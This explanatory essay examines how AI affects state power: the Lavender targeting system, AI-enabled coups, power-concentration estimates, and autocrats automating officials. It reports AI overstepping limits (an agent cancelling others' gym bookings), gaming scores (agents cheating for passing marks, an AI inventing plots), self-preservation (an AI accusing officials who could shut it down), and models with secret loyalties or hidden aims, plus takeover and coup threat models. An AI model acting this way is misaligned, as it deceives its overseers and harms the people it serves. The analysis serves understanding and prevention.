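Measuring what the technology adds requires holding the politics constant. The Chinese study does this fairly well, because the same party ruled every prefecture throughout. The weather still affected unrest less where the police had more facial recognition. Likewise, Carter and Carter found more repression in autocracies that received Huawei's technology than they would have expected without it. These governments already wanted to control their populations, and the technology seems to have helped them do it.

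So the evidence supports the claim about political actors but not the stronger idea that AI makes no difference. Someone who accepts both findings could try to reduce the harm by strengthening the courts, privacy laws and elections that restrain governments, or by restricting AI sales to governments that lack them. Restricting sales would help only if AI makes a difference.

The comparison between regimes has another weakness. A dictator and a mayor in a democracy may order different features from the same company. The mayor might want to find stolen cars, while the dictator might want to find everyone who attended a funeral. Part of the apparent effect of the regime may therefore come from differences in the product. Politics would still be the ultimate cause, since the ruler chose the features, but banning particular features might then work better than banning sales altogether.

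More importantly, this evidence doesn't show whether AI would ever seek power of its own. A program that only matches faces couldn't defy the police, so finding that the police were responsible for what it did is reassuring only about that kind of program. We can infer little from it about an AI agent with access to the same cameras and permission to decide how to keep order.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system reportedly suggested whom the army should kill, which goes further than using facial recognition to help the police find someone they are looking for. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, gave the first account of the system in April 2024, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used AI to find targets. Lavender had no weapons, and the officers said a human approved every name.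 Warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned Terminator-style autonomous weapons, as Fortune (2024) noted.

The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everybody a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for those traits in everyone else. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 doesn't name Lavender, but it gives examples of traits such a system might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

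At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers use Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man had entered his family's home, where the air force usually bombed him.

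The army rejects most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. The two accounts differ on nearly every important point:

| | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
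| What a mark on the list meant | Officers should treat it like an order | It did not confirm that anyone was a lawful target |
| Who checked it | An officer, often for about 20 seconds | An analyst, who had to examine the case independently |
| Civilian deaths | For a junior militant, up to 15 or 20 were acceptable | Commanders assessed each strike individually |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. But some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Both could be telling the truth if officers ignored the directives, whether or not their superiors allowed it.

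The denial that AI identifies militants is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. That sounds much more like Lavender as the officers described it than like a database. He also stressed that people make the final decision.

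### Twenty seconds

One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender chose and checked only that it was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it chose a woman, because the militant groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a mistake about a man. If a militant had given his old phone to his brother, Lavender might mark the brother, and the officer would hear a male voice and approve him as a target.

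People often attribute failures like this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system. Someone with this bias might follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Some of what B. describes fits this explanation, since the officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

But automation bias is a mistake made by someone who is free to disagree. These officers said that the army had told them to accept the machine's judgement and that their superiors shouted at them for more targets. Training them to be more sceptical would have done little good, because a phone call gave them no evidence to assess. To make human review meaningful, the army would have had to give them the evidence, enough time to read it and permission to say no.

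At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If checking each name took a day, one officer would need roughly 150 years, and the army could not have reviewed a list this long without an enormous staff. Fast review therefore helped make the policy possible, as it would for a ministry that wanted to freeze 37,000 bank accounts.

None of this means that the machine was in charge. According to the officers, people made all the decisions that determined how many would die:

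- The army chose to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as someone it could bomb at home, where it had previously reserved this for senior commanders.
- Officers set the rating above which a person became a target, and lowered it on days when they ran short of targets.
- The army raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill with each junior militant, from none to as many as 15 or 20.
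- It dropped the requirement to check each name properly, knowing that about one in ten was wrong.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". That label draws attention away from this list. A different government could have used the same software to choose which cases an analyst should spend a week on.

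Still, Lavender doesn't fit the claim about political actors as neatly as the case of the minister who freezes a party's bank accounts. The minister chose the party, but nobody chose the brother with the second-hand phone. The commanders decided that people of a certain kind would die and roughly how many mistakes they would accept, and the software largely determined who those people were. The commanders had very firm control over the policy but close to nominal control over any single death. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) argues that such military systems redistribute responsibility in unforeseen ways. A commander can say that an officer approved each name, and the officer can say that he was told to trust the list.

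B. defended the system by saying that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grieving soldiers may well make worse decisions than software, but to know whether they did, we would need the error rate of officers who worked under the same pressure without Lavender. Even if Lavender made fewer errors per name, it could still have led to more wrongful deaths by making the list so much longer.

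### When the systems don't work

Even if the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no connection with Hamas's military wing. It probably didn't hold, because the army measured it on one sample, and lowering the rating threshold adds people who look less like militants. B. said that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as examples of operatives, which would make such mistakes more likely.

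RUSI concludes that Israel's use of AI in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy, though sellers and generals often promise both. Csernatoni and colleagues say that hype, myth and venture capital help make AI-driven warfare look inevitable. One of them, Marijn Hoijtink, describes how officials and technology companies have presented Ukraine as a laboratory for new weapons. She argues that armies that treat war as an experiment are hard to criticise, because they can describe any failure as a lesson for the next version.

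Going by the Chinese results, a police force that bought cameras without facial recognition in the hope of preventing protests probably wasted its money. Sales figures and company press releases about a "safe city" don't show whether the technology worked.

An AI system can make a government more powerful even if it doesn't work well. People may stay away from a demonstration because they believe the cameras will recognise them, whether or not that's true. When the system does pick out the wrong person, that person suffers for the mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses one good customer in ten loses money and so has a reason to fix its software, but a government that wrongly arrests one person in ten may lose nothing unless courts, the press or voters hold it to account.

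## Could AI let a few people rule without the cooperation of others?

The police forces that bought facial recognition and the army that used Lavender still needed people. Somebody had to knock on the suspect's door, and an army officer had to approve each name from Lavender, even if he spent only 20 seconds on it. People in these jobs can refuse, leak or stall. If AI did their work, a ruler might no longer need their cooperation.

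### Why rulers need other people

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so he needs his subjects to spy for him and falls when enough of them stop serving him. Two centuries later, David Hume wrote that rulers have "nothing to support them but" opinion. Dean Ball quotes Hume in *These Parchment Barriers* and explains that rulers have needed the willing cooperation of soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state and taxpayers to fund it. Ball runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though he was giving his own views.

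In the selectorate theory of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, the selectorate is everybody with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the ruler can't do without. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a supporter who defects to a challenger has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. A dictator who needs 100 officers out of 10,000 can expect their loyalty, because a traitor would have about a 1% chance of keeping his privileges. A democratic leader needs millions of voters and can't bribe them one at a time, so decent public services are a cheaper way to keep their support.

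Even people who have seized power can lose it when others won't cooperate. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gave the example of Ghana in the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers had taken over the government there, but discontent spread so widely through society that they handed power back to a more democratic regime.

Refusing a single order can also matter. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an uproar, and within ten months Nixon had left office. An AI system in the attorney general's place might have carried out the order, and there would have been no resignation for the newspapers to report.

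### How ten battalions can beat ninety

Coup plotters don't need the support of most of the army. Davidson takes his explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so what each soldier does depends on what he expects the others to do.

Suppose an army has 100 battalions. The commanders of 90 dislike the plotters, but each will resist only if he expects most of the others to resist too. The other ten battalions seize the radio station and announce that the army has taken power. If nobody contradicts them, each of the 90 commanders concludes that the others have accepted the takeover and stays in barracks, so the plotters win. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions a coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 soldiers and one in Ghana that took only ten.

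The same logic makes military coups rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. These countries are more vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader needs many helpers and has to keep giving them reasons to help.

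### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues call a seizure of power that relies on AI an AI-enabled coup. They focus on AI that beats the best human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond the AI of the day. They think such AI would give plotters three advantages.

A workforce of AI systems could have a singular loyalty, with every system obeying one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the government and insists that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. He might just be tired of slow officials, but he would no longer depend on people who could resign rather than carry out his orders.

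AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, particularly once AI has replaced the staff who might notice. AI systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the systems they help to build. An army might then test its robots carefully and still miss the loyalty, because it began years earlier in another organisation's software.

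How worrying this is depends on how well inspectors can detect it. In 2025, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. A government that buys AI without the right to see how the company trained it would be in the same position as the team that failed.

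Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour this might give them by dividing the computing power of the largest AI company by the amount that one copy needs:

Number of copies = computing power available / computing power per copy

By one forecast, the largest company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of it at once. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

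About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end of this range, the company would have a quarter as many workers, which is still a lot if they all work on drones. At the high end, it would have 2,500 times as many, and it is hard to see how anyone without similar AI could keep up.

These advantages reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an excellent adviser could ask how to get loyal robots into the army. Davidson told Filan that it would be enough for 10% of the robots to be loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a confused constitutional crisis, as in the earlier case of the ten battalions.

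### A president automates the army

Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to a coup. In the one most relevant to governments, the head of state already commands the army.

If a rival power starts replacing its soldiers with robots, a popular president could say that his country will lose the next war unless it does the same, and he may well be right. The legislature can refuse him the money, or give it on condition that the army buys from several independent suppliers. Generals may also delay, because they tend to be cautious about untested weapons. But if enemy robots are gathering at the border, a legislator who warns that some future president could use the country's own robots for a coup will sound rather paranoid.

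Somebody then has to decide whom the robots obey. The president can reasonably argue that they should obey him, because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, and nobody settles which comes first. This stage is probably the best time to stop a coup. If orders have to pass through several officers, or if senior officers and judges can block them, the president can't direct the whole force by himself. Outside testers could also check whom the robots obey in mock constitutional crises.

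The army begins to deploy the robots, but human units are still an obstacle as long as they can reach the capital and talk to one another. The president has also brought AI into the civil service. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, the tax office could audit every donor to the opposition and leave the president's own donors alone. Judges can rule against this, officials can leak it and voters can throw him out. But the vote is a much weaker check if software he controls has also replaced the electoral commission's staff.

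Suppose the president loses the election anyway. He declares an emergency and orders the robots to surround the legislature. His AI advisers have written a legal justification and chosen the arguments most likely to persuade the robots. The robots might still refuse. Human commanders could call them back, but only if the chain of command runs through those commanders. The human units could intervene, but each has to believe that the others will. The president could use AI to break into the army's communications and tell every unit that the rest have accepted the new order.

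After that, the president has to run the country, which is where the soldiers in Ghana failed. Strikes can bring down a government that needs the strikers' work, but they are much less effective if AI can do that work. The president could eventually replace his closest allies with AI as well. Foreign governments could threaten him, unless his country's lead in AI were so large that he could ignore them.

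Getting past one of these five stages can make the later ones easier. A president who can bully the legislature over the budget will find it easier to get his way over the chain of command, and once he controls the robots, human units and strikers both have less power over him. So even if each stage had an even chance of stopping him, he would succeed more often than the roughly 3% of the time he would if the chances were independent (½ multiplied by itself five times). He is also much easier to stop early. A legislator who wants a condition in a procurement contract has to argue for it, while a battalion commander who intervenes at the end is risking his life.

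### Where the 23% comes from

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried an attempt to estimate how likely such outcomes are. According to nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. (The name is the author's username on the forum LessWrong.)

The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions come true would therefore put the chance that they come true and this happens at about 11.5%. They would need a separate estimate for worlds in which alignment fails.

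A head of government is involved in most of the risk. The two largest routes are quite different:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This needs no coup at home, because the autocrat is already in charge. The danger is that his country's lead becomes large enough to dominate everyone else.
- The head of government of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Presumably each has what the other lacks. The company has the AI, while the politician has legal authority and commands the people who would normally stop the company.

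Routes in which only company leaders seize power add up to about 8%. nonplus puts this figure so low mainly because a government would probably notice if one of its own companies were gaining too much power, and could step in.

That is a good reason to worry less about a company that openly builds a private army. It applies less to secret loyalties, which are designed to be hidden from the government. An estimate for company leaders should therefore depend heavily on how good inspections are. Anyone who thinks secret loyalties are nearly impossible to detect should raise the 8% considerably.

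The numbers are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can help a forecaster notice something they had missed, but the result is still a guess, and small changes in the inputs can change it a lot. Suppose a route has four steps. If each is 70% likely given the ones before, the route is 24% likely. At 60% each it is 13% likely, and at 80% each it is 41% likely. Few people could say with confidence whether their hunch about a robot army in 2045 is nearer to 60% or 80%. The author does say that the ranges are wide.

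Other forecasters reach very different numbers because they ask different questions. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that the present course leads to stable autocracy by default at more than 50%, based partly on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. An autocracy can have far more than 25 people in charge, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But neither can be checked against past cases, since nobody has yet seen one of either kind.

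The comparison between routes is more useful than the total because one person made all the estimates in the same way, so any general pessimism or optimism would partly cancel out. If the comparison is even roughly right, laws that restrain only AI companies would leave most of the risk in place, and a law that gave the head of government control over those companies might increase it.

### Would it work?

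A robot coup needs very reliable robots. When Israeli intelligence staff checked a sample of the targets picked by Lavender, an AI targeting system, about one in ten was wrong. Many mistakes like that on the first morning would undermine a president who is trying to convince everybody that he has already won. He also can't easily rehearse. Davidson and colleagues expect that somebody planning a coup with AI may have to find out which systems would cooperate, much as human plotters have to sound out officers. If the president can't tell, the serious risk may deter him. Even if he succeeds, he has to worry about whether the AI will stay loyal.

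This objection is much stronger against a sudden coup than a slow one. An AI system that picks opposition donors for tax audits can make many mistakes and still frighten people out of donating. A leader who dismantles a democracy over ten years needs a robot army only at the end, if at all.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with robots still needs people to supply chips and electricity, make repairs and maintain the software. Suppose 20 engineers keep the system running and only 30 people in the country could do the job. In selectorate theory, W/S is then two-thirds. An engineer who defects has a good chance of being just as important to the next ruler, so the engineers have much less reason to be loyal than the dictator's 100 officers did. Until AI could do their work too, the ruler would depend on them more than most dictators depend on any general.

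Rulers may find it easier to replace tax revenue than engineers. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable, because they don't have to keep taxpayers content. Davidson and colleagues think revenue from AI could have the same effect, and Ball expects that states may one day live off the output of data centres. This could weaken a democracy without anyone planning a coup. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

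The president's opponents could have AI as well. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check whether politicians' claims fit the evidence and their earlier statements. Such checks now take time and expertise, so making them quick and easy could reduce what politicians gain by lying. AI could also help judges with their work, and generals could use it to check whether a message from headquarters was real.

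Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had equally good AI. They expect the best AI to be in fewer hands in future, because it is getting more expensive to build and governments may centralise the work. But they also list reasons to expect the opposite: more organisations had started to train models close to the frontier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly caught up with relatively little computing power.

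Much therefore depends on how large a lead one group can build. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years or so. A rival four months behind would then be like someone using GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep to a subject, against someone using ChatGPT. This estimate is also subjective, but people who expect AI to be evenly spread have to rule out a lead of that size. Power is quite widely spread at the moment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%.

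Even well-informed opponents need somebody to act for them. A court can rule that a president's state of emergency is unlawful, but it has no troops and relies on the police or the army to enforce the ruling. If the police and soldiers are robots that follow the president, the ruling will make no difference.

### Whose ambition?

A coup of this kind could happen even if all three claims that make up the view of government AI as a mere tool are true. The robots may have no drive for power and take no control that their commander didn't ask them to take, and the harm may come entirely from what he wants. People who think that AI is only a tool should therefore find this threat especially serious, because robots might be perfect tools in a way that human soldiers have never been.

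AI systems with secret loyalties are a little harder to classify. Suppose an army robot secretly obeys the head of an AI company and arrests the cabinet on his orders. To the army, the robot has seized control that no one with legitimate authority over it asked for, but it is still following a person's instructions rather than seeking power for itself.

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible coup plotters start out wanting much less than total power, and some may believe that only they can prevent a catastrophe. A leader might not consider a coup until an AI adviser pointed out that it was the best way to achieve his other aims. Power would then be an instrumental goal for the leader too.

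An AI takeover, in which the AI itself ends up in charge, would need many of the same abilities, but the motive would be in a different place:

| | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who seeks power | A leader or small group | The AI, at least as a means to something else |
| What the AI does with its orders | Carries them out | Disobeys, or obeys only until it can stop |
| Useful abilities | Hacking, strategy, persuasion, weapons design | The same |
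| How it could stay hidden | Somebody deliberately gave the AI a secret loyalty | The AI acquired a hidden aim in training |
| Effect of making AI more obedient to its operator | Makes it easier | Makes it less likely |

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is much more worried about a takeover by AI itself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of one at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His estimate can't be compared with the 23% to show which danger is greater, because the 23% assumes that AI does what its controllers intend, and his is for a world where it doesn't. He also thinks that the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take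 over completely. AI agents used in a coup wouldn't need that ambition, because the person directing them would have it.

If the AI was misaligned and its developers hadn't noticed, a president might also use it to seize power and then lose that power to it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, thinks a human coup would make it very easy for the AI to take over, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it under control.

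Some people think the distinction between a human takeover and an AI takeover is unimportant. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article, records two of their objections to it. One is that most takeovers will involve both humans and AI seeking power, so it will be hard to tell at the time who is behind them. The other is that most of the value of the future is lost either way.

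Military AI could help a commander stage a coup, or it could seize power for itself. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent either one, though a civilian watching the robots from a window may not be able to tell which is happening. Training the AI to obey its commander more reliably reduces the risk of a takeover by the AI but increases the risk of a coup, unless somebody also limits what one commander can order. Inspecting it for hidden aims helps against both, because an inspector can look for such an aim without knowing whether a person put it there.

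## Would rulers stay in command of AI that replaced their officials?

A president who replaced his soldiers and civil servants with AI would no longer need their cooperation, but he would still have to find out whether the AI was doing what he wanted. Rulers have always had this difficulty with human officials. Economists call it the principal-agent problem.

### The principal-agent problem

People delegate jobs they lack the time or skill to do themselves. For the same reason, they can't see everything their agents know or do, so they lose some control whenever they delegate. A provincial governor knows how good the harvest was and the ruler doesn't, so the governor can report a bad one and keep some of the grain. If a tax collector brings in very little, the ruler can't easily tell whether the collector is unlucky, lazy or taking bribes.

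Principals usually respond by checking on their agents and punishing the ones they catch. Suppose a customs officer could take a $10,000 bribe, but would lose a job and pension worth $100,000 to him if caught. If he cares only about money, he will take the bribe unless his chance of being caught is at least 10%. Inspectors can raise that chance, but they cost money and may take bribes too.

An AI agent avoids some of these problems. It has no relatives to favour with jobs, and its principal can test it on thousands of invented cases, which no official would tolerate. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that a legislator may now rely on lobbyists, who answer to a corporate patron, to turn his principles into the technical language of a bill. He might do better with a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control.

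But using the word "trustworthy" assumes that the problem has been solved. The legislator wanted help because he couldn't draft the clauses himself, so he will struggle to check them. He also can't threaten software with the loss of its pension, as he could an official. He has to rely on its training and instructions, which may reward or permit the wrong thing. In *Essays*, Schneier (2026) mentions an AI agent that got somebody into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. The agent did what the customer had asked, and a customer who checked only the booking would not have noticed anything wrong.

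### Loyal fools and brilliant generals

The problem is worse for dictators, because their officials can overthrow them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment writes on the Human Rights Foundation's website that from 1945 to the late 1980s, autocrats most often fell to coups by regime insiders.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that the beloved generals who win wars are also best placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over talented ones, and their states govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier discuss how AI might change this in "The AI Autocrat", which Foreign Affairs published on 1 October 2026.

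Argentina's military dictatorship seems to have staffed its secret police this way. In *Диктатуры и автократии держатся на HR-отделах*, Сизоненко describes a study which found that the worse an officer had done at the academy, the more likely he was to end up in Battalion 601, which tortured people and made them disappear. A few years there could bring a promotion he would not have earned in the regular army, so he had good reason to please the regime.

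Some invented numbers show why a dictator might prefer a bad general. Suppose he is about to fight a war and has a 20% chance of falling from power if he loses. If *c* is the chance that his commander stages a coup first and *d* is the chance of defeat, the dictator falls with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × *d* × 0.2.

| Commander | Chance of a coup | Chance of defeat | Chance that the dictator falls |
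|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant general | 10% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Mediocre general | 1% | 50% | 10.9% |
| Perfectly loyal AI, as good as the brilliant general | 0% | 20% | 4% |

The dictator is safer with the mediocre general, although his country is much more likely to lose the war. He would be safer still with the AI. He would do better with it than with either general as long as the chance that it turned on him, or that somebody turned it on him, stayed below about 7%, but he has no reliable way to estimate that chance.

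### Watching officials or doing without them

Gunitsky and Schneier think AI could help dictators in two ways: by keeping a closer watch on officials and by replacing them.

China has tried watching its officials more closely. Its Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Such a system makes somebody like the customs officer more likely to be caught, without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. But Gunitsky says the system probably worked too well. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The state still needed those officials, and they evidently had enough influence to protect themselves.

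Plotters are harder to find than embezzlers, who tend to leave traces in bank and property records. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the Journal of Democracy in April 2026, describes a "calibration dilemma" in choosing the threshold that any system needs to predict who is a threat. If the ruler sets it low, he punishes many harmless people and creates a backlash, but if he sets it high, he misses real threats.

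Suppose 100 of a state's 100,000 officials are plotting against the ruler. A system that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the other officials will flag 90 plotters and 999 innocent people. If the ruler arrests them all, he may well create more enemies than he removes. If he raises the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only 0.1% but catches half the plotters, he will arrest 50 plotters and about 100 innocent people, and the other 50 plotters will keep plotting. According to the article, rulers alternate between the lower and higher thresholds, as in China.

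If AI replaced officials, rulers would no longer need to watch them. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated, and that she likes this because they need no salary and "won't get arrested". Meduza's *At the margaritas of madness* (2024) reports her remarks, but Techdirt's *Editor in Chief of RT, Russia's Main Propaganda Network* (2024) questions whether to believe her.

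Gunitsky adds that artificial anchors won't run onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television in March 2022. But Ovsyannikova was an editor who burst in behind the anchor, so an artificial anchor would not have stopped her. A ruler who replaces anchors with AI still depends on the staff who work off camera.

Some governments want AI to do much more of their officials' work. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. But office work is easier to automate than arrests. Jie (Jason) Lian in the Journal of Democracy calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem". AI may identify a protester, but the regime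 still needs henchmen to deal with him, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

### The new praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier expect automation to disappoint autocrats mainly because a ruler would still depend on a few engineers to keep the AI running and couldn't judge their work. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne.

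The engineers could help overthrow a ruler without using force themselves, because they decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. They could make a deal with a challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler in his position might rely on a dashboard without knowing that someone had stopped updating it.

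When IT specialists began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky thinks it gave these benefits to the whole profession because a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will free rulers from their subordinates, but it doesn't show that rulers will be worse off. Engineers command no troops and would need an ally who did. A ruler could also have two teams check each other's systems, as dictators often do with rival security services. That would help only if someone competent could tell him which team was right when they disagreed.

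The argument also depends on AI continuing to need human maintenance. Gunitsky expects it to for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. If that researcher is right, the ruler will no longer risk betrayal by engineers, but he will also have no engineers to warn him if the AI acts against him.

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems and would have to rent them. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Schneier recounts that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. The government did not lift the controls until 30 June. A ministry that had replaced its staff with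 one of those models would have been unable to do their work for more than two weeks.

A government can avoid this danger by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. Many Chinese models are open, but Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) points out that they come with the Communist Party's censorship. The supplier's politics may also have less obvious effects. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike posed as users connected with groups that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, and asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write code. The code had far more errors and security flaws than the code other users got from identical requests, according to Philenews' *Πώς η AI γίνεται εργαλείο πολιτικής προπαγάνδας*. The difference could be an accident of training,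 but a government that ran the code would have the flaws either way.

Gunitsky notes that rulers have often protected themselves against coups by choosing foreign guards, such as the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors. Foreigners usually have fewer friends among the local nobility. The same is probably true of a foreign AI company, so it is unlikely to seize power. It is much more likely to withdraw its service at a bad moment.

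### Advice that a dictator can't check

Yuval Noah Harari thinks the AI itself could end up in command. Jakobson reports in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* that Harari regards AI as a better bureaucrat than any human, one that easily handles the databases and regulations people find exhausting. A dictator could easily come to trust such a system more than his ministers.

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari imagines an AI that wakes a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to assassinate him, and offers to kill the minister first. If the dictator refuses, he may be dead by morning. If he agrees because he always trusts the system, the AI decides who survives in his government, and he is little more than its puppet. Harari concludes that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by AI, because the AI might need to manipulate only one frightened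 ruler.

A ruler can lose command without noticing. After a stroke, António Salazar, the dictator of Portugal, still believed he headed the government, although Marcelo Caetano had replaced him. Newspapers printed for him alone left out the Moon landing because he disliked Americans. Alexander Baunov tells the story in Radio Svoboda's *Путин теряет уважение*. He sees it as an absurd extreme of a dictator's usual dilemma, which is that a ruler who restricts what others can know sooner or later restricts what he knows himself.

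Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI advisers to make autocrats stronger. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he lists a "virtual Bismarck" among the technologies that autocracies could use against their citizens, alongside swarms of autonomous weapons. But Bismarck is a poor example of a brilliant adviser who leaves the ruler in charge, because he often got his way with Kaiser Wilhelm I, who reportedly complained that it wasn't easy to be emperor under him.

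Amodei and Harari could both be right about different sorts of advice. A dictator can check an AI's harvest forecast every autumn and stop relying on it if it keeps being wrong. But if he kills his defence minister because the AI reported a plot, he may never learn whether there was one.

Harari's scenario could happen even if the AI had no aim of its own. In the example of the 100,000 officials, more than nine in ten of the people the system flagged at the lower threshold were innocent, so a ruler could kill the minister because of a false alarm. A badly chosen score could have the same result. If the security ministry judged its AI by how many plots it uncovered, the AI could learn to invent some, much as OpenAI's agents learned to cheat for passing marks.

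An AI that wanted to stay in operation would have a reason to accuse the officials who could switch it off, whereas ordinary mistakes would have little to do with whether an official threatened it. The AI might also keep accusing those officials after somebody changed its score. A dictator who had already dismissed his independent investigators would find this pattern very hard to notice.

### What frightened people don't write

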